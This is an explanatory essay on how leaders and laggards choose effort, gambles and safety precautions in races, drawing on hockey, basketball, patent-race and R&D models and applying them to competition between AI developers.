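# Risk-taking by leaders and laggards in races, from sport and patents to AI

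## Effort, gambles and safety cuts: what competitors choose in a race

A race is a contest in which competitors pursue the same goal and the reward depends on who gets there first, or on who has come furthest when time runs out. Athletes race for medals, firms for patents, and AI companies to build the most capable systems. One competitor is usually ahead long before the finish, and a common prediction is that the leader then turns cautious while those behind take long shots. Economists have worked on this prediction since the 1980s, and it now also comes up in debates about AI, where the worry is that trailing companies or states would be the quickest to drop safety precautions. But dropping precautions is a different choice from taking a long shot, and a competitor may have good reason to do one and not the other.

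### The empty net

On 9 December 2025, the Vegas Golden Knights of the National Hockey League (NHL) were losing 4–3 to the New York Islanders with seconds to play. Vegas had replaced its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, a move known as pulling the goalie. According to Sports Illustrated's *Buzzer Beater Bonanza Takes Over NHL*, Pavel Dorofeyev tied the game with 14 seconds left, scoring on a rebound after a few quick passes and a shot. *In the nick of time* (Graham, 2025) reported that Vegas then lost the shootout, the tie-break after extra time. The goal still earned Vegas a point, because the league gives one point for a defeat after extra time and none for a defeat in normal time.

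Pulling the goalie is a bad move if the aim is to outscore the opponent on average. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, calculated the scoring rates from the NHL's 2015–16 season. A team at full strength had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. With its goalkeeper off, its chance nearly doubled to 1.18%, while the opponent's roughly quadrupled to 2.58%. But a team that is one goal down near the end needs a goal to change the result, and it has little to lose by conceding, since a two-goal defeat is no worse than a one-goal defeat. If the rates hold for a full minute, pulling the goalie raises its chance of scoring from about 4% to about 7%.

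If the team that is one goal ahead made the same substitution, another goal would add little to a lead that already wins the game, while the chance of conceding an equaliser over the same minute would rise from about 4% to more than 14%. The substitution has the same effect on the expected score for either team, but it helps the trailing team, which needs a goal to draw level, and hurts the leading team, which only needs to avoid conceding.

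The leader is the competitor who is ahead at a given moment, and the laggard is the one who is behind. They can swap places many times before the end. The gap is the distance between them in progress or capability. A contest is winner-take-all if only first place earns a reward. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022) starts from a model of this kind, in which a fixed prize goes to the best performer. The last minute of a hockey game is close to winner-take-all. A market is not winner-take-all if the second-best firm still sells a good deal, so a laggard there has something to lose.

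### How hard to try, and how widely to scatter the results

A competitor in a race decides at least three things: how much effort to put in, how risky an approach to take, and how many precautions to take. Effort means the resources that go into the race, such as money, working hours or computing power. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) gives several examples in which effort and risk are separate choices. A chief executive decides how hard to work and also whether the firm's research is innovative or conservative. A Formula 1 team chooses a daring or a conservative engine before the season, then decides how hard to push on each race weekend.

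Suppose a laboratory can pick one of two projects that cost the same. The steady project yields 10 units of progress for certain. The risky one yields 4 units or 16, with equal probability, so its average is also 10. The projects differ in variance, which measures how widely the possible results are spread as the average squared distance from their average. The variance is zero for the steady project and 36 for the risky one, because both of the risky project's results lie 6 units from the average. Whether the laboratory should choose the risky project depends on how much progress its rival will make.

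| Rival's final progress | Chance of winning with the steady project | Chance of winning with the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

A gamble, in this sense, is any choice that spreads out one's possible results. The risky project leaves the average unchanged, which makes it what Kim and colleagues call a fair gamble and other economists call a mean-preserving spread. A gamble can also lower the average. If the bad result of the risky project were 0 instead of 4, its average would drop to 8, but a laboratory facing a rival on 12 should still choose it. Pulling the goalie also lowers the average result. Leaders sometimes accept a lower average in order to narrow the spread. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) cites a study which found that teams defending a three-point lead in the final seconds should generally foul on purpose. The foul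 gives away points on average, because the opponent gets two free throws, but it removes the chance of a three-point shot that would tie the score.

Each competitor's best choice usually depends on what the others do, so theorists look for an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each competitor, in which no competitor can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Equilibrium analysis shows that effort and gambling affect each other, and that the rules determine whether being able to gamble raises or lowers effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto summarise a 2002 result by the economist Hvide, in which two equally able players who choose both effort and risk may end up taking the highest possible risk and making very little effort. The more luck decides the outcome, the less they gain from working hard. Kim and colleagues reach a different result by assuming that a gamble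 can wipe out a contestant's output but cannot push it below zero. If each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, and there are enough contestants, people allowed to gamble put in more effort on average than people who are not. A competitor's appetite for risk therefore cannot be inferred from its budget, because a laboratory that spends heavily may be spending on its most predictable projects.

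### Why a safety cut is not simply a gamble

Hockey also illustrates the remaining choice, whether to take precautions. In 1969 a stick fractured the skull of the Boston player Teddy Green, and the press asked why professionals still played without helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling took up the question in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Vanity and fear of ridicule were part of the reason, but many players also believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. EconPort's *Hockey Helmet Rules Game*, a classroom exercise based on the same problem, lists the supposed benefits of playing without one: less overheating, slightly better sight and hearing, and a more intimidating look.

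Going without a helmet is a safety cut: the player gives up a precaution to gain speed or performance, and accepts a higher chance of harm. It differs from the risky research project in an important way. That project made progress more uncertain and left its average alone. The player without a helmet expects to play a little *better*, shift after shift, and the added uncertainty concerns an injury and not the score. The reasoning that tells a leader to refuse gambles therefore does not tell it to keep its helmet on. A small, dependable improvement in performance is useful to a team that wants to hold a lead, just as it is to a team that wants to catch up. Whether laggards cut safety more than leaders is a separate question from whether they gamble more, and it needs its own evidence. (Some choices are both at once. A firm that releases a product after half the usual tests gains time, and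 may also find that the product fails in the market.)

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory race in which progress was certain but harm was a matter of chance. Players competed in pairs and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of a setback, which rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player certain to lose faced no risk of one. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this result comes from an exploratory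 analysis, and the experiment did not support the preregistered hypotheses.

In that experiment, as with the helmets, the risk is private, meaning that the harm falls only on the competitor who takes it. The choice still affects others, because a player without a helmet is a slightly harder opponent, which gives them a reason to leave theirs off too. Economists call such a side effect an externality. Schelling quotes a player who thought it foolish to go without a helmet, went without one because everyone else did, and expected that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

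Some economic models of AI development assume that disasters are shared, meaning that they harm all competitors, whoever caused them. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for example, a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what every laboratory had at stake, and a laboratory that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. A player who puts on a helmet gets the whole benefit of it, but a laboratory that slows down to test its systems protects its rivals as much as itself, bears the delay alone, and remains exposed to whatever its rivals do.

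Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are not in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, gives the example of people who appear in AI-generated intimate images without their consent. They suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not. The report also notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to firms that put speed first. A developer that harms only outsiders, and never has to compensate them, would have a motive to cut safety whether it was ahead or behind.

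### Rival accounts of what the laggard does

In the best-known account, the laggard gambles because it has little to lose. Jacober and Santos-Pinto credit the economist Bronars with the first analysis of this kind, in 1986, in which a trailing player picks a high-risk strategy to catch up and a leading player picks a low-risk one to protect the lead. Cabral (2003) applied the idea to research in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*. In Cabral's model, two firms race without a fixed end and choose between low-variance and high-variance technologies. Under certain conditions, but not in every race, the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one.

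According to another line of work, the laggard gives up because the race is probably lost, while leaders and near-equals push hardest. Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, found this pattern in several kinds of contest, including races, tugs-of-war and elimination tournaments. The tendency of a competitor who is far behind to reduce effort or drop out is called the discouragement effect, and it helps to explain why contestants together often spend much less than the prize is worth. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives the example of the American presidential primaries, where an early result in New Hampshire can dampen competition in the states that vote later.

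Both accounts can be true of the same firm, since one concerns risk and the other effort. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) shows both in a model where two firms compete through two stages of innovation. In equilibrium, the leader invests more than the follower, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average.

Rank itself may also change how much risk people want to take, because they care about their position for its own sake. The accounts above consider only competitors who want the prize and work out the odds. Last-place aversion, for instance, is a dislike of being ranked at the bottom, beyond the money lost by being there. Someone with that dislike might accept a bad bet to get out of last place even if no prize depended on it. Economists have also modelled competition for status, and Kim and colleagues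 note that gambles arise in equilibrium there too.

Telling these accounts apart requires knowing what the competitors are choosing. A study that finds trailing firms cutting their research budgets supports the discouragement effect but does not show whether those firms gamble. The size of the gap also matters, since laggards may gamble when they are close behind and give up when they are far behind. In the invented case above, the risky project gives the laboratory an even chance against a rival on 12 but no chance against a rival on 20, so in the second case it may do better to save its money. For safety cuts, it also matters a great deal who bears the harm. A laggard that ignores a private risk because it expects to lose anyway may still have plenty to lose in a disaster that would hit everyone.

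Real competitors may not behave as the calculations recommend. In Asness and Brown's model, a team that is one goal down should pull its goalie with 5 minutes and 40 seconds left, but NHL coaches commonly waited until the last minute or so. Asness and Brown suspect that coaches fear blame, because a team that loses 5–0 after an early gamble looks far worse than one that loses by a single goal. Coaches have since become bolder. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* reports that goalies now leave the ice earlier, and that empty-net goals rose from 2.4% of all NHL goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season. Basketball players make a different mistake. They rightly take more risks when their team is behind, but a study cited in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* found that they also take more when it is far ahead.

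## Why a trailing competitor should gamble and a leader play safe

The argument for gambling when behind is arithmetic, and it is simplest for a single contest between two competitors in which the higher score takes the whole prize. Each competitor has an average score, which reflects ability, and luck pushes the actual score above or below it. The laggard is the competitor with the lower average.

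### One contest, one result each

Suppose that each score follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that one side's luck has nothing to do with the other's. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, describes how wide the curve is. Now subtract the laggard's score from the leader's. The difference follows a bell curve too. Its average is the gap, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, because luck on either side can move it. The laggard wins if the difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

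Φ(−gap / √(leader's variance + laggard's variance)).

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. It is 50% at zero and shrinks quickly as x becomes more negative. In *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, Skinner (2011) ranks strategies in basketball and American football by the same ratio.

Extra variance from either competitor makes the denominator larger, which brings the ratio closer to zero and the laggard's chance of winning closer to 50%. Gambling by either side therefore helps the laggard and hurts the leader.

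Suppose the laggard trails the leader by 10 points. Each competitor can choose a safe approach with a standard deviation of 5 points or a risky one with a standard deviation of 20. The choice doesn't change a competitor's average score. The laggard's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard plays safe | 8% | 31% |
| Laggard gambles | 31% | 36% |

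The laggard does better by gambling and the leader does better by playing safe, whatever the other does. In equilibrium, only the laggard gambles, and it wins 31% of the time.

The laggard should gamble even if this lowers its average score considerably. Against a leader who plays safe, its chance of winning falls back to 8% only if the gamble lowers its average by about 19 points, which nearly triples the gap. The leader has a much weaker reason to play safe than the laggard has to gamble. Against a laggard who gambles, the leader should gamble too if doing so adds 4 points to its average.

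Skinner works out the same trade-off for a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching entirely from twos to threes lowers the team's expected score by 10% and raises the variance by about 90%. The switch improves the team's chance of winning once it is behind by more than roughly 0.39 points for each possession (turn with the ball) it has left. With 20 possessions to go, that is a deficit of about 8 points.

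Switching to riskier shots early in a long game is usually a mistake. The effect of a difference in average points per possession grows in proportion to the number of possessions, while the spread from luck grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A team with plenty of time should therefore take the shots that score most on average. For the same reason, an underdog benefits from a short game. Skinner notes that the Minnesota Timberwolves had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers over seven games, but nearly an even chance of outscoring them in any given minute. A weaker team can even gain from running down the clock while it is slightly behind.

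In a larger field, a competitor may want to take risks even without being behind. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) studies contests in which a fixed proportion of entrants win. A riskier performance improves a contestant's chances if fewer than half win, and a safer one does if more than half win. With ten equal entrants and one prize, a typical performance loses, so all ten have a reason to gamble.

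### Races that continue

A firm in a research race can gamble this year, look at the result and choose again next year. So it has to consider what a better or worse position would be worth later, not just who would win if the race stopped now.

Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, modelled a race in which the players' choices affect how much the lead fluctuates but not its average direction. At every moment, each player earns a return that rises with their lead but stays between a floor and a ceiling. Players who give future returns a lot of weight play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

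The leader plays safe and the laggard gambles largely because payoffs have a ceiling and a floor. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, explains the reasoning for a related model, in which a firm with a long enough lead already earns the maximum. That firm gains little from a longer lead and has a good deal to lose if its rival catches up, so it wants the gap to stay the same. Its rival earns the minimum and loses little by falling further back, so it wants the gap to change. Economists call the value of the leader's position concave, because each further step ahead is worth less than the one before, and the value of the laggard's position convex, because each step ahead is worth more.

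If each further step ahead is worth more than the last, and firms care mainly about immediate profits, the leader gains from variance instead of the laggard. The prediction that leaders play safe and laggards gamble therefore depends on certain conditions. Cabral's 2003 paper gives sufficient conditions for this pattern, but it may also appear when they aren't met.

How much risk each side should take depends on the model. Usvitskiy (2022), in *Strategic risk-taking in dynamic contests*, solved a model of a winner-take-all contest with any number of periods, in which both players choose a level of risk in every period. The leader takes the lowest level available and the laggard takes the highest. Their personal attitudes to risk don't matter, because there is only one prize and each player wants the best chance of winning it. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability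 in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, also found that weak contestants should maximise variability and strong ones minimise it. In some of their contests, however, a contestant whose position is neither very weak nor very strong does best with an intermediate level.

These models hold effort fixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, firms also choose how much to invest, and the follower still tends to choose the riskier path. Firms in this model compete harder in the later stages of innovation than in the earlier ones.

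### When the laggard can also quit

A laggard in a real race can also quit rather than keep spending on a contest it will probably lose. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds this option to a model of risk-taking. The title refers to a very long, desperate throw in American football.

Two competitors race for a prize of value P. At every moment, each sees both positions and either drops out for good or pays a running cost c to continue. A competitor who continues chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Per unit of time, the safe action produces one unit of progress, while the risky action produces 1 + π units on average, with variance σ², and π can be negative. Success arrives at a random moment, at rate λ, and the competitor who is ahead at that moment takes the whole prize. Both competitors discount later payments at rate r.

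In equilibrium, the laggard gambles for as long as it stays in the race, however poor the risky move is on average. If it played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never change. The laggard would then do better to quit than to keep spending resources on a prize it could not win.

The laggard does quit once the gap reaches a certain size, which Liu calls k*. This threshold rises if the prize grows relative to the running cost, and falls if the risky move gets worse. A higher rate of success makes the race more profitable but leaves the laggard less time to catch up, so k* first rises with the rate and then falls. If the risky move loses its variance, k* shrinks to zero, and the model reduces to older patent-race models in which the slightest lead makes the rival give up.

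The leader's behaviour depends on how good the risky move is:

- **Low return** (π is zero or negative). The risky move is no faster on average than the safe action, and the leader never uses it.
- **High return** (π/σ is at least ½√(r + λ) × f). The risky move is so much faster on average that both competitors always use it. The factor f depends on λP/c, which measures how profitable the race is. It rises from 0, when even a certain winner would only just cover the running cost, towards 1.
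- **Medium return** (π is positive but below that threshold). The leader plays safe while its lead is small and gambles once its lead exceeds a second boundary, k**, which is smaller than k*.

Some invented numbers make the three cases easier to compare. Measure progress in years of safe work. Let the prize be worth ten years of running costs, let success arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, which means an average wait of five years, and set the discount rate at 5% a year. After a year of the risky move, the standard deviation of progress is one year. The threshold for a high return is then π = 0.17, and solving Liu's model gives these results:

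| Average yearly progress with the risky move | Return | What the leader does | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Low | Always plays safe | 1.04 years |
| 1.0 | Low | Always plays safe | 1.18 years |
| 1.1 | Medium | Plays safe up to a lead of 0.63 years, then gambles | 1.48 years |
| 1.2 | High | Always gambles | 1.66 years |

The laggard gambles in all four rows. In the first, it accepts a move that halves its average progress, and it holds out almost as long as it would if the gamble did not reduce its average progress.

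The medium case contradicts the usual picture of a cautious leader. The leader turns down a move that is 10% faster on average when its lead is half a year, but takes the same move when its lead is one year. With the longer lead, a bad result is unlikely to let the laggard back into the race, and a good result may widen the gap enough to make the laggard quit, leaving the leader with no rival. Liu calls this the preemptive motive.

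Even so, the leader, unlike the laggard, never accepts a lower average speed in exchange for more variance. It gambles only if the risky move is faster on average. Greater speed can also make cutting safety attractive to a leader.

Liu proves that each of these equilibria is the only one that satisfies the standard equations for games of this type, but leaves open whether there are equilibria that don't satisfy them. The reasoning also applies to races where the laggard has a small chance of succeeding from behind and the loser gets a smaller prize. A sponsor who wants success as soon as possible should offer a single prize only if the budget is small. With a larger budget, a nearly equal split keeps both competitors from ever dropping out.

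### Choosing a different path from the leader

So far, the two sides' luck has been unrelated, but two laboratories that try the same idea will tend to succeed or fail together. Correlation measures how closely two results move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move in step, and is negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Positive correlation makes the difference between the scores less variable, because luck that lifts both scores equally doesn't change the gap. The formula for the laggard's chance therefore subtracts twice the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations from the sum of the variances.

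In the earlier example, the gap is 10 points. If both sides gamble with a standard deviation of 20, the laggard wins 36% of the time when the gambles are independent, 13% when their correlation is 0.9, and never when they are perfectly correlated. A leader who plays safe against the same gamble loses 31% of the time. In this example, the leader therefore does better by copying the laggard's gamble than by playing safe if the correlation between the two gambles exceeds about 0.47.

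In a race between two boats, the leader shadows the other so that both meet much the same wind, a tactic sailors call covering. Cabral uses this comparison to explain a model of research in which firms have fixed budgets and choose only which path to follow. For instance, two laboratories working on superconductors might each have to pick a type of ceramic to test. If they pick the same one, it works for both or for neither, whereas picking different ones makes their chances independent.

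Suppose that path A succeeds half the time in each period and path B 40% of the time. If both firms take A, the gap between them never changes. If the laggard takes B while the leader takes A, the laggard gains a step with probability 20%, when B works and A fails. It falls another step behind with probability 30%, when A works and B fails. The laggard is more likely to lose ground than gain it on B, but it can catch up only by taking a different path from the leader.

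The leader wants to take the same path as the laggard, who wants to take a different one. If the paths are equally promising and the firms choose at the same time, the game resembles matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Each firm then picks at random with equal probability, because any predictable choice would help its rival. If one path is slightly better, the leader picks it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time. The leader therefore tends to pull further ahead, even though both firms spend the same amount.

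Cabral proves this only under fairly strict assumptions. The two paths must be nearly equally promising, and either the leader must be far ahead or other restrictions on payoffs and patience must hold. Cabral conjectures that the leader's advantage would grow faster if it could see the laggard's choice before making its own, and that the reverse order would work against the leader. The number of competitors also matters, because a boat that leads a whole fleet cannot cover every rival at once. Gaba and colleagues nevertheless give similar advice for large fields with few winners, where they say a contestant should try to make its results less correlated with everyone else's.

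However, a laggard may take an unusual path simply because it lacks expertise in the usual one. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, describes how Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two physicists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, found a record-breaking superconductor in the 1980s. Most specialists expected progress to come from organic compounds, but Bednorz and Müller worked with perovskites, a family of oxides that few people thought promising. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and that field became harder to learn as it advanced.

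In Andrews's model, the standard approach costs more the further a firm falls behind, because the firm has more knowledge and equipment to acquire. The cost of the "crazy" approach stays the same, although it succeeds less often for the same effort. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy approach because it is better value, not because the follower prefers variance or wants to differ from the leader. A trailing laboratory's eccentric project is therefore weak evidence for the variance argument unless we know something about what the conventional project would have cost.

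### When the leader should gamble too

The leader's caution in the first example depends largely on the bell curve. Suppose instead a gamble adds or subtracts exactly 15 points, with equal probability, and the laggard is again 10 points behind. If both sides play safe, the laggard always loses. If only the laggard gambles, it wins half the time, because a success puts it 5 points ahead. If the leader also takes an independent gamble of the same size, the laggard wins only a quarter of the time, when its own gamble succeeds and the leader's fails.

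The leader's gamble doubles the variance of the difference between the scores, from 225 to 450, but halves the laggard's chance of winning. The winner depends only on which side of zero the difference falls, however widely the results spread. If the laggard's gamble succeeds, a leader who plays safe loses by 5 points, so gambling can only help. If the laggard's gamble fails, the leader is 25 points ahead and would still win after losing 15.

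Gambling every time would not suit the leader either. The laggard could then play safe and win whenever the leader's gamble failed, which is half the time. In equilibrium each side gambles at random with a probability of two-thirds, and the laggard wins one contest in three. The leader gambles exactly as often as the laggard. (If both could bet on the same coin, the leader would want to copy the laggard's bet, since the laggard can never win when the two scores rise and fall together.)

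A competitor with an advantage may also choose high risk to save effort. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model, two equally able players overrate their own ability, so each believes they are the favourite. They choose how much risk to take and then how hard to work. Low risk appeals to a favourite because luck is less likely to upset the result, but it also makes both players work harder, and neither gains an advantage from the extra work. Players therefore choose low risk if they think their advantage is large and high risk if they think it is small.

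A narrow lead therefore gives little reason to expect the leader to be cautious. Anderson and Cabral reach a similar conclusion in a model without effort costs. They give a condition under which both players choose the risky strategy while neither is far ahead, and one of them soon takes a large lead as a result.

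## Why a trailing competitor may give up while leaders and near-equals push hardest

A laggard can gamble only while it is still in the race, and staying in costs money. A competitor one step from the finish wins the whole prize with its next step, while a competitor two steps away gets only a closer contest, which will cost more money and may still end in defeat. Each further unit of effort is therefore worth less to the laggard than to the leader, and a laggard who sees this will spend less or leave. Most models built on this reasoning predict that leaders work harder than laggards and that everyone works hardest when the competitors are nearly level.

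### What one more step is worth

In a hypothetical race, two firms compete for a $64 million patent that goes to the first to win two rounds. A firm's chance of winning a round equals its share of total spending on that round, and neither firm gets its money back. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, uses this rule, known as a lottery contest, to explain the discouragement effect.

The calculation starts from the last round and works backwards. If each firm has won one round, the next round decides which one gets the $64 million prize. In equilibrium, each firm spends a quarter of that, $16 million, and wins half the time. Reaching this point is therefore worth 32 − 16 = $16 million to each firm.

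Now suppose one firm leads by one round to nil. If the leader wins the next round, it gets $64 million. If it loses, it goes to a deciding round, which is worth $16 million to each firm, so the leader gains $48 million by winning. The laggard reaches the deciding round if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so it gains only $16 million by winning. The leader has three times as much at stake, so it spends three times as much. The full results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

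| Position | Gain from winning the round | Spending on the round | Chance of winning the round | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, no rounds won | 42 | 10.5 | 50% | 11.5 |
| Ahead by one round | 48 | 9 | 75% | 43 |
| Behind by one round | 16 | 3 | 25% | 1 |
| Level, one round each | 64 | 16 | 50% | 16 |

The two firms together spend $21 million on the first round and $12 million on the second. If the laggard draws level, they spend $32 million on the third.

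The laggard still has a one-in-eight chance of winning the patent, and that chance is worth $8 million on average. But it has to spend $3 million now and has a one-in-four chance of having to spend another $16 million in the deciding round, for an average total of $7 million. Most of what it could gain by catching up would be spent in the deciding round.

The effect is stronger when luck matters less. Konrad shows that if the higher spender always wins the round, two firms that are level going into the deciding round will together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. Catching up is then worth nothing to the laggard, so it doesn't spend anything.

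A longer race doesn't remove the problem. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* analyses a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting a fixed number of rounds ahead. As the lead grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, even when the finish is still many rounds away.

### Pre-emption and leapfrogging

In an extreme case, any head start ends the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms seeking the same discovery. A firm's chance of finding it at any moment rises with its experience, the time it has already spent on research, and both firms work at the same fixed pace. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only with enough experience. One firm alone would profit over the whole project, but if two firms stayed to the end, both would lose money.

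Suppose one firm starts a week before the other. At some date it will have enough experience to break even over the rest of the race, whatever its rival does, and from then on it will never quit. The other firm, with a week's less experience, would still lose money by continuing, so it would quit at that date. Its research up to then would also have lost money, so it does best to drop out at the start, leaving the leader with no rival. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter used in mathematics for an arbitrarily small quantity.

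The laggard gives up even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. It has no way to become the favourite, since at equal pace it stays a week behind for ever. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways a laggard can leapfrog the leader, by which they mean only overtaking it in progress, not winning by luck from behind.

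Dividing the research into stages is one way to give the trailing firm a chance to overtake. If a preliminary invention has to come before the final one, the firm with less experience may make it first and take the lead, and its rival may then quit. Depending on costs and on the value of the patent, the laggard may leave at once, stay for a limited time or race on indefinitely.

The other is secrecy. In this version each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it takes no step, one step or two, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Taking two steps at once costs more than twice as much as taking one. For a numerical case, let the patent be worth 20, one step cost 1 and two steps cost 3, with the leader one step from the finish:

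- **Level.** Both firms take two steps, because the patent goes to the firm with more total progress if both finish in the same period. Together they spend 6.
- **Laggard one step behind.** The leader takes two steps with a probability of 70% and otherwise one. The laggard takes two with a probability of 20% and otherwise quits. Together they spend 3 on average.
- **Laggard two steps behind.** The laggard quits, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace for 1.

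If firms learn about each other's work sooner, for example because they are open about their progress, a smaller lead is enough to make the laggard give up. If they learn instantly, any lead ends the race, because the leader can respond before the laggard catches up.

### Who works harder, and when

Firms in these models have few choices besides staying in and quitting. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) lets them work at any pace. Two firms must each complete two equally difficult phases, such as research and development. Working faster raises the chance of a breakthrough, but each increase in pace costs more than the last. Each firm knows immediately when the other completes the first phase.

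Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works faster than the laggard and that both speed up if the laggard catches up. The former leader now has more to lose from being slow, and the former laggard is only one breakthrough from the prize. Each also speeds up because the other does. For example, if firms have no fixed costs, don't discount the future and face costs that quadruple when they double their pace, the leader in the model works about one and a half times as fast as the laggard. If the laggard catches up, the former leader speeds up by about three-quarters and the former laggard more than doubles its pace.

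The effects are less certain when one firm first pulls ahead. A leader that discounts the future may speed up because it is closer to the prize, but it may also relax because its rival is less of a threat. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader sped up and the laggard slowed down or quit. Quitting was most likely when fixed costs were high, the prize was small or the firms discounted the future heavily.

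Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that in a tug-of-war model of two firms, the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. These results hold in their other model, a two-dimensional race, only under certain conditions.

A firm may try hardest when it is slightly ahead rather than exactly level. Hammond (2025), in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*, solved a continuous tug-of-war that never formally ends. Players spend heavily around one position, which Hammond calls the battlefield, and sharply less on either side of it, where the trailing player's spending falls faster than the leader's. In a case that Hammond plots, each player spends most just after taking the lead.

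However, these results depend on whether past research improves a firm's later chances of success. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, unfinished work on a phase doesn't, so a firm's chance of completing the phase depends only on its current effort. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) assumes instead that past research keeps raising the chance of discovery. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can then cut its spending and still have a good chance of winning. As the race goes on, the laggard eventually works harder than the leader, and total spending need not be highest when the two are level.

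Doraszelski gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace. By Doraszelski's account, Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000. The project sped up when a serious rival appeared, as Harris and Vickers predict. Celera's success does not fit their model, in which a follower works less than the leader and should rarely overtake it. Which model suits a given race probably depends on whether unfinished work is still useful later. Experiments already under way continue to produce results after a firm cuts its budget, but a failed attempt at a single decisive milestone may be worth nothing.

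### What keeps a laggard in the race

Like leapfrogging and secrecy, an insecure lead gives a laggard more reason to continue. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* compares the tug-of-war with a contest in which a player must win a certain number of rounds in a row. Losing a round shortens the leader's advantage by one step in a tug-of-war but wipes it out in the other contest. The laggard therefore stays hopeful, and if the required run is long enough, the players together spend almost the full value of the prize. A tug-of-war that sometimes returns to its starting point at random can have the same effect. A technology race may resemble these contests more than a steady tug-of-war if a new method can suddenly make the lead worthless.

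Spillovers also help the laggard. Grossman and Shapiro consider a leader that licenses the result of its first phase. The laggard then draws level without doing the research, and may stay in a race it would otherwise have left. Both firms then work at the fastest pace in the model. Licensing can still raise their joint profits, for instance when both are in a hurry and two laboratories can do the work more efficiently than one. A leaked or copied result would close the gap in the same way, but the leader would receive no fee.

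A prize for second place matters mainly if the laggard has to keep working for it. In the example with the $64 million patent, suppose the loser receives $16 million whatever it does. The difference between winning and losing falls to $48 million, and all spending falls by a quarter. If the firms instead receive $16 million for each round they win, the laggard's gain from winning the next round rises from $16 million to $36 million. Its spending rises from $3 million to about $8.4 million, and its chance of winning the round rises from 25% to 37.5%. A company that can sell its intermediate products has a similar incentive, because catching up earns it money even if it never takes the lead.

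Fear of defeat can have a similar effect. Konrad describes a tug-of-war in which the loss from defeat is larger than the gain from victory. A player close to defeat then has more at stake than its opponent and fights so hard that the opponent gains nothing by pushing it there. The two may stay near the middle indefinitely without exerting any effort.

Falling behind can even encourage competitors who are unsure what the prize is worth. *Fighting for Lemons* models competitors with private information about a prize that has the same value for everyone. Losing a round suggests that the rival has good reason to think the prize is valuable, which can offset the discouragement of being behind.

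### Why a narrow gap may be the dangerous moment

In the patent example, suppose that skipping a safety precaution raises a firm's chance of winning the current round by 10 percentage points, and that spending stays at the levels in the table. Skipping it is then worth $6.4 million to each firm in the deciding round, $4.8 million to a firm one round ahead and $1.6 million to a firm one round behind. If skipping it also exposes the firm to an average of $3 million in damages, only the laggard keeps the precaution.

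The ranking changes if an accident would instead put the firm out of the race, because the leader then has much more to lose than the laggard. The leader would take the shortcut only if the risk of elimination were no more than about 8%, compared with 17% for a firm in the deciding round and 29% for the laggard. Whether the leader or the laggard will cut safety more therefore depends both on the pressure to win and on whether an accident would mean a fixed bill or the loss of the firm's position.

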